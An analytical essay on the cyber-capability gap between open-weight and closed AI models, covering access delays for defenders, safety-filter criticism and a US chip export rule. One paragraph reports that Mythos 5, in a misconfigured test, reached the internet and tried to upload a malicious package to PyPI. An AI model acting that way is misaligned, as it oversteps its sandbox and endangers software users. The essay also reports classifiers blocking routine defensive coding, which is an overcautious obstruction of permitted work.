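In October 2026 Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated the gap for the research group Epoch AI. The group combines the results of several cybersecurity tests into one score for each model, called the Cyber ECI. The method is to take the best open-weight model's score and look up when closed models reached that level. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores:

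| Model | Weights | Released in 2026 | Cyber ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | March | 157 |
| GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai | Open | Best open model in October | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | April, to partners | 165 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | Best closed models in October | 171 |

GLM-5.3 falls between the best closed models of March and April, so it is six to seven months behind. It still had not matched Mythos Preview more than six months after Anthropic's first partners received that model. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores are based on only a few tests, so a difference of two or three points may not mean much.

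In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured general ability instead, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, and Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, so the gap at release was 64 days. When Raschka counted again on 3 December, he got 93 days, because the gap grows by one day every day until a better open model appears. An estimate therefore depends partly on its date.

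The 64-day figure is the more useful of the two for a defender because it measures how long that level of ability was available only from closed models. Raschka notes that it may understate the developers' real lead, since they may have had equally good private models earlier. It is also weak evidence about hacking ability, since a model can catch up in mathematics and essay writing while remaining mediocre at hacking.

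In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between leading open-weight models and the closed frontier at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. The institute considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. CAISI, its American counterpart, reached a similar conclusion in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, also from July 2026, which found that the model's cyber skills matched those of Claude Opus 4.6 from February.

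UK AISI cautioned that these results could not be used to predict how soon open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. A later joint test by the two institutes gave some reason to expect that this would take longer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest levels of an exploit development test. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block any of this work.

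An open model weaker than Mythos can still do damage. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. As with the OCaml repair in August, the defender has already done the hardest part of the attacker's work by finding the flaw, so finding it first doesn't protect users whose updates arrive late.

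In October companies disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to speak of "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models started to materialise. Lambert's best guess is that more people and resources are now going into repairs. A rise in disclosed flaws fits that guess, because defenders disclose flaws in order to fix them, but it doesn't show how many attackers had found the same flaws.

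### What a three-month wait uses up

Suppose an open-weight model matches Mythos 5's hacking skills L days after Mythos 5 is released, and a partner has to wait W days after the release for access to Mythos 5. The partner then has L − W days in which it can use Mythos 5 and most attackers can't use anything as good. ENISA waited 93 days, which is 51 percent of L if L is six months (about 183 days).

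| Assumed lead | Share used by a 93-day wait | Days left |
|---|---|---|
| 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap at release, general ability) | All of it | 0 |
| 4 months, or 122 days (UK AISI's lower figure) | 76% | 29 |
| 6 months, or 183 days (Epoch AI's lower figure) | 51% | 90 |
| 7 months, or 213 days (the upper figure for both) | 44% | 120 |

Even in the six-month case, if repairs took the customary 90 days, ENISA would have had to find and report every flaw on its first day for all of them to be fixed before attackers caught up. An organisation admitted on 9 June could have spent its first three months searching and still had time for repairs.

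Partners can also face the same wait for each new version. Anthropic released version 5.1 only 84 days after version 5. At that pace, a partner that needs 93 days to negotiate access to each version will always be one behind. A standing agreement covering new versions would avoid this, but Anthropic would have to trust the partner with capabilities that nobody has tested yet.

European users still got the partners' repairs to widely used software during the wait. The delay mattered most for software used only in Europe, such as a national health system's records system or a regional power company's control system, because few of the early partners had reason to examine it.

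Nobody has to wait like this for access to an open-weight model. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after Z.ai released the model. UK AISI also uses open-weight models for safety research that requires looking inside a model, which a customer of a remote service can't do. Open-weight models are often the easiest for a small country's institute to study, even though they are the hardest to control.

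### Wider access or a small top tier

Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who had defended Fable 5 in June, thought its return in July solved only part of the problem. She argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that Anthropic's retrained classifier now obstructed the routine coding and debugging that defenders do every day. Most organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos, so they are left with the filtered version. She also expected other American developers to make their filters too sensitive because they wanted to avoid export controls themselves.

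Moussouris did not say how much defensive work the filter blocked. In her most vivid example, a question about bee flatulence set off a different filter, one for biological weapons. Her case is strongest for small organisations, which can't get an exemption by calling someone at Anthropic. According to BDM, Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity safeguards in September with Fable 5.1, so the filter she complained about lasted about two months.

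Moussouris also wrote that export controls do nothing to slow attackers who have open-weight and foreign models, but the measurements don't quite support that. In July the best open model hacked about as well as a closed model from February, and Mythos Preview was well ahead of both. Keeping Mythos from attackers therefore denied them a more capable model than any they could download yet. Moussouris is right that this advantage is temporary, and she wanted to abolish only the safeguards most likely to hinder defenders.

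Around the time ENISA received the model, Anthropic disclosed an accident that supports keeping the least restricted tier small. In a badly configured test, Mythos 5 reached the open internet and tried to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code. Every organisation that runs such a model with few safeguards can make a similar mistake. If each has a 1 percent chance of making one in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mistake that year is about 40 percent with 50 organisations (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and about 87 percent with 200.

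These percentages are invented, and most mistakes would probably do little harm. Two hundred organisations would also find and fix more flaws than fifty. The accident is a better reason to admit partners that can isolate their tests properly than to settle on any particular number. ENISA's negotiations over secure access were slow, but they dealt with a real danger.

### The chip rule of 19 November

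The United States also tried to slow its rivals by limiting their access to the computers used to train and run models. American rules had restricted sales of advanced chips to China for years, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre in another country. BIS (2026) presented a new rule as a way to stop such remote access from getting around the restrictions. The rule took effect on 19 November and also formally removed the unenforced control on model weights.

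An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. Morrison Foerster explains that these are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS sets the threshold for "significant" at a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on.

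A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so 750 such chips reach the threshold (750 × 16,000 = 12,000,000). Running at full speed, they would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the limit in the abandoned control on model weights. The new threshold therefore covers much more than the training of the largest models, and a data centre could reach it by running a popular chatbot for a Chinese company.

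The rule has several provisions against obvious evasions:

- Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a provider can't stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between two buildings.
- If a data centre takes on a Chinese customer after the chips arrive, the change of use can itself require a licence.
- Putting American chips inside a foreign-made server does not exempt them, however small their share of its value.
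- Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

BIS had said for years that using software on somebody else's server is not an export. The new rule therefore controls the chips, which do cross borders, and makes the licence depend on who will use them remotely. It is formally a control by purpose, but because the forbidden purpose is serving a particular kind of customer, in practice it works as a control by recipient, combined with a limit on computing power.

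The rule does not depend on what the customer's model does. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 chips in Malaysia to train a classifier against weapons requests counts the same as one that trains a model to break into hospitals. A French company could train the hospital-hacking model on those chips without counting towards the threshold. Ignoring the model's purpose makes the rule much easier to check than the June order was, since a data centre usually knows who pays for its chips and how many each customer uses. A customer could still evade the rule by hiding its parent company.

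To reduce the risk that advanced chips will be passed on to China, the BIS rule now also requires licences for those going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the sale, so a Singaporean company may need a licence for chips that a qualifying American company can install in Singapore without one.

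The rule does not stop people from downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro or any other model that is already public. It can only delay later Chinese models, which might lengthen the lead that defenders rely on. How much it would do so is uncertain because companies outside China also publish weights. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, the best American open-weight model. By Raschka's measure, Ergo matched Fable 5's general ability 175 days after Fable 5 came out. If American companies keep up that pace, the lead in general ability will stay near six months even if the rule stops every Chinese laboratory.
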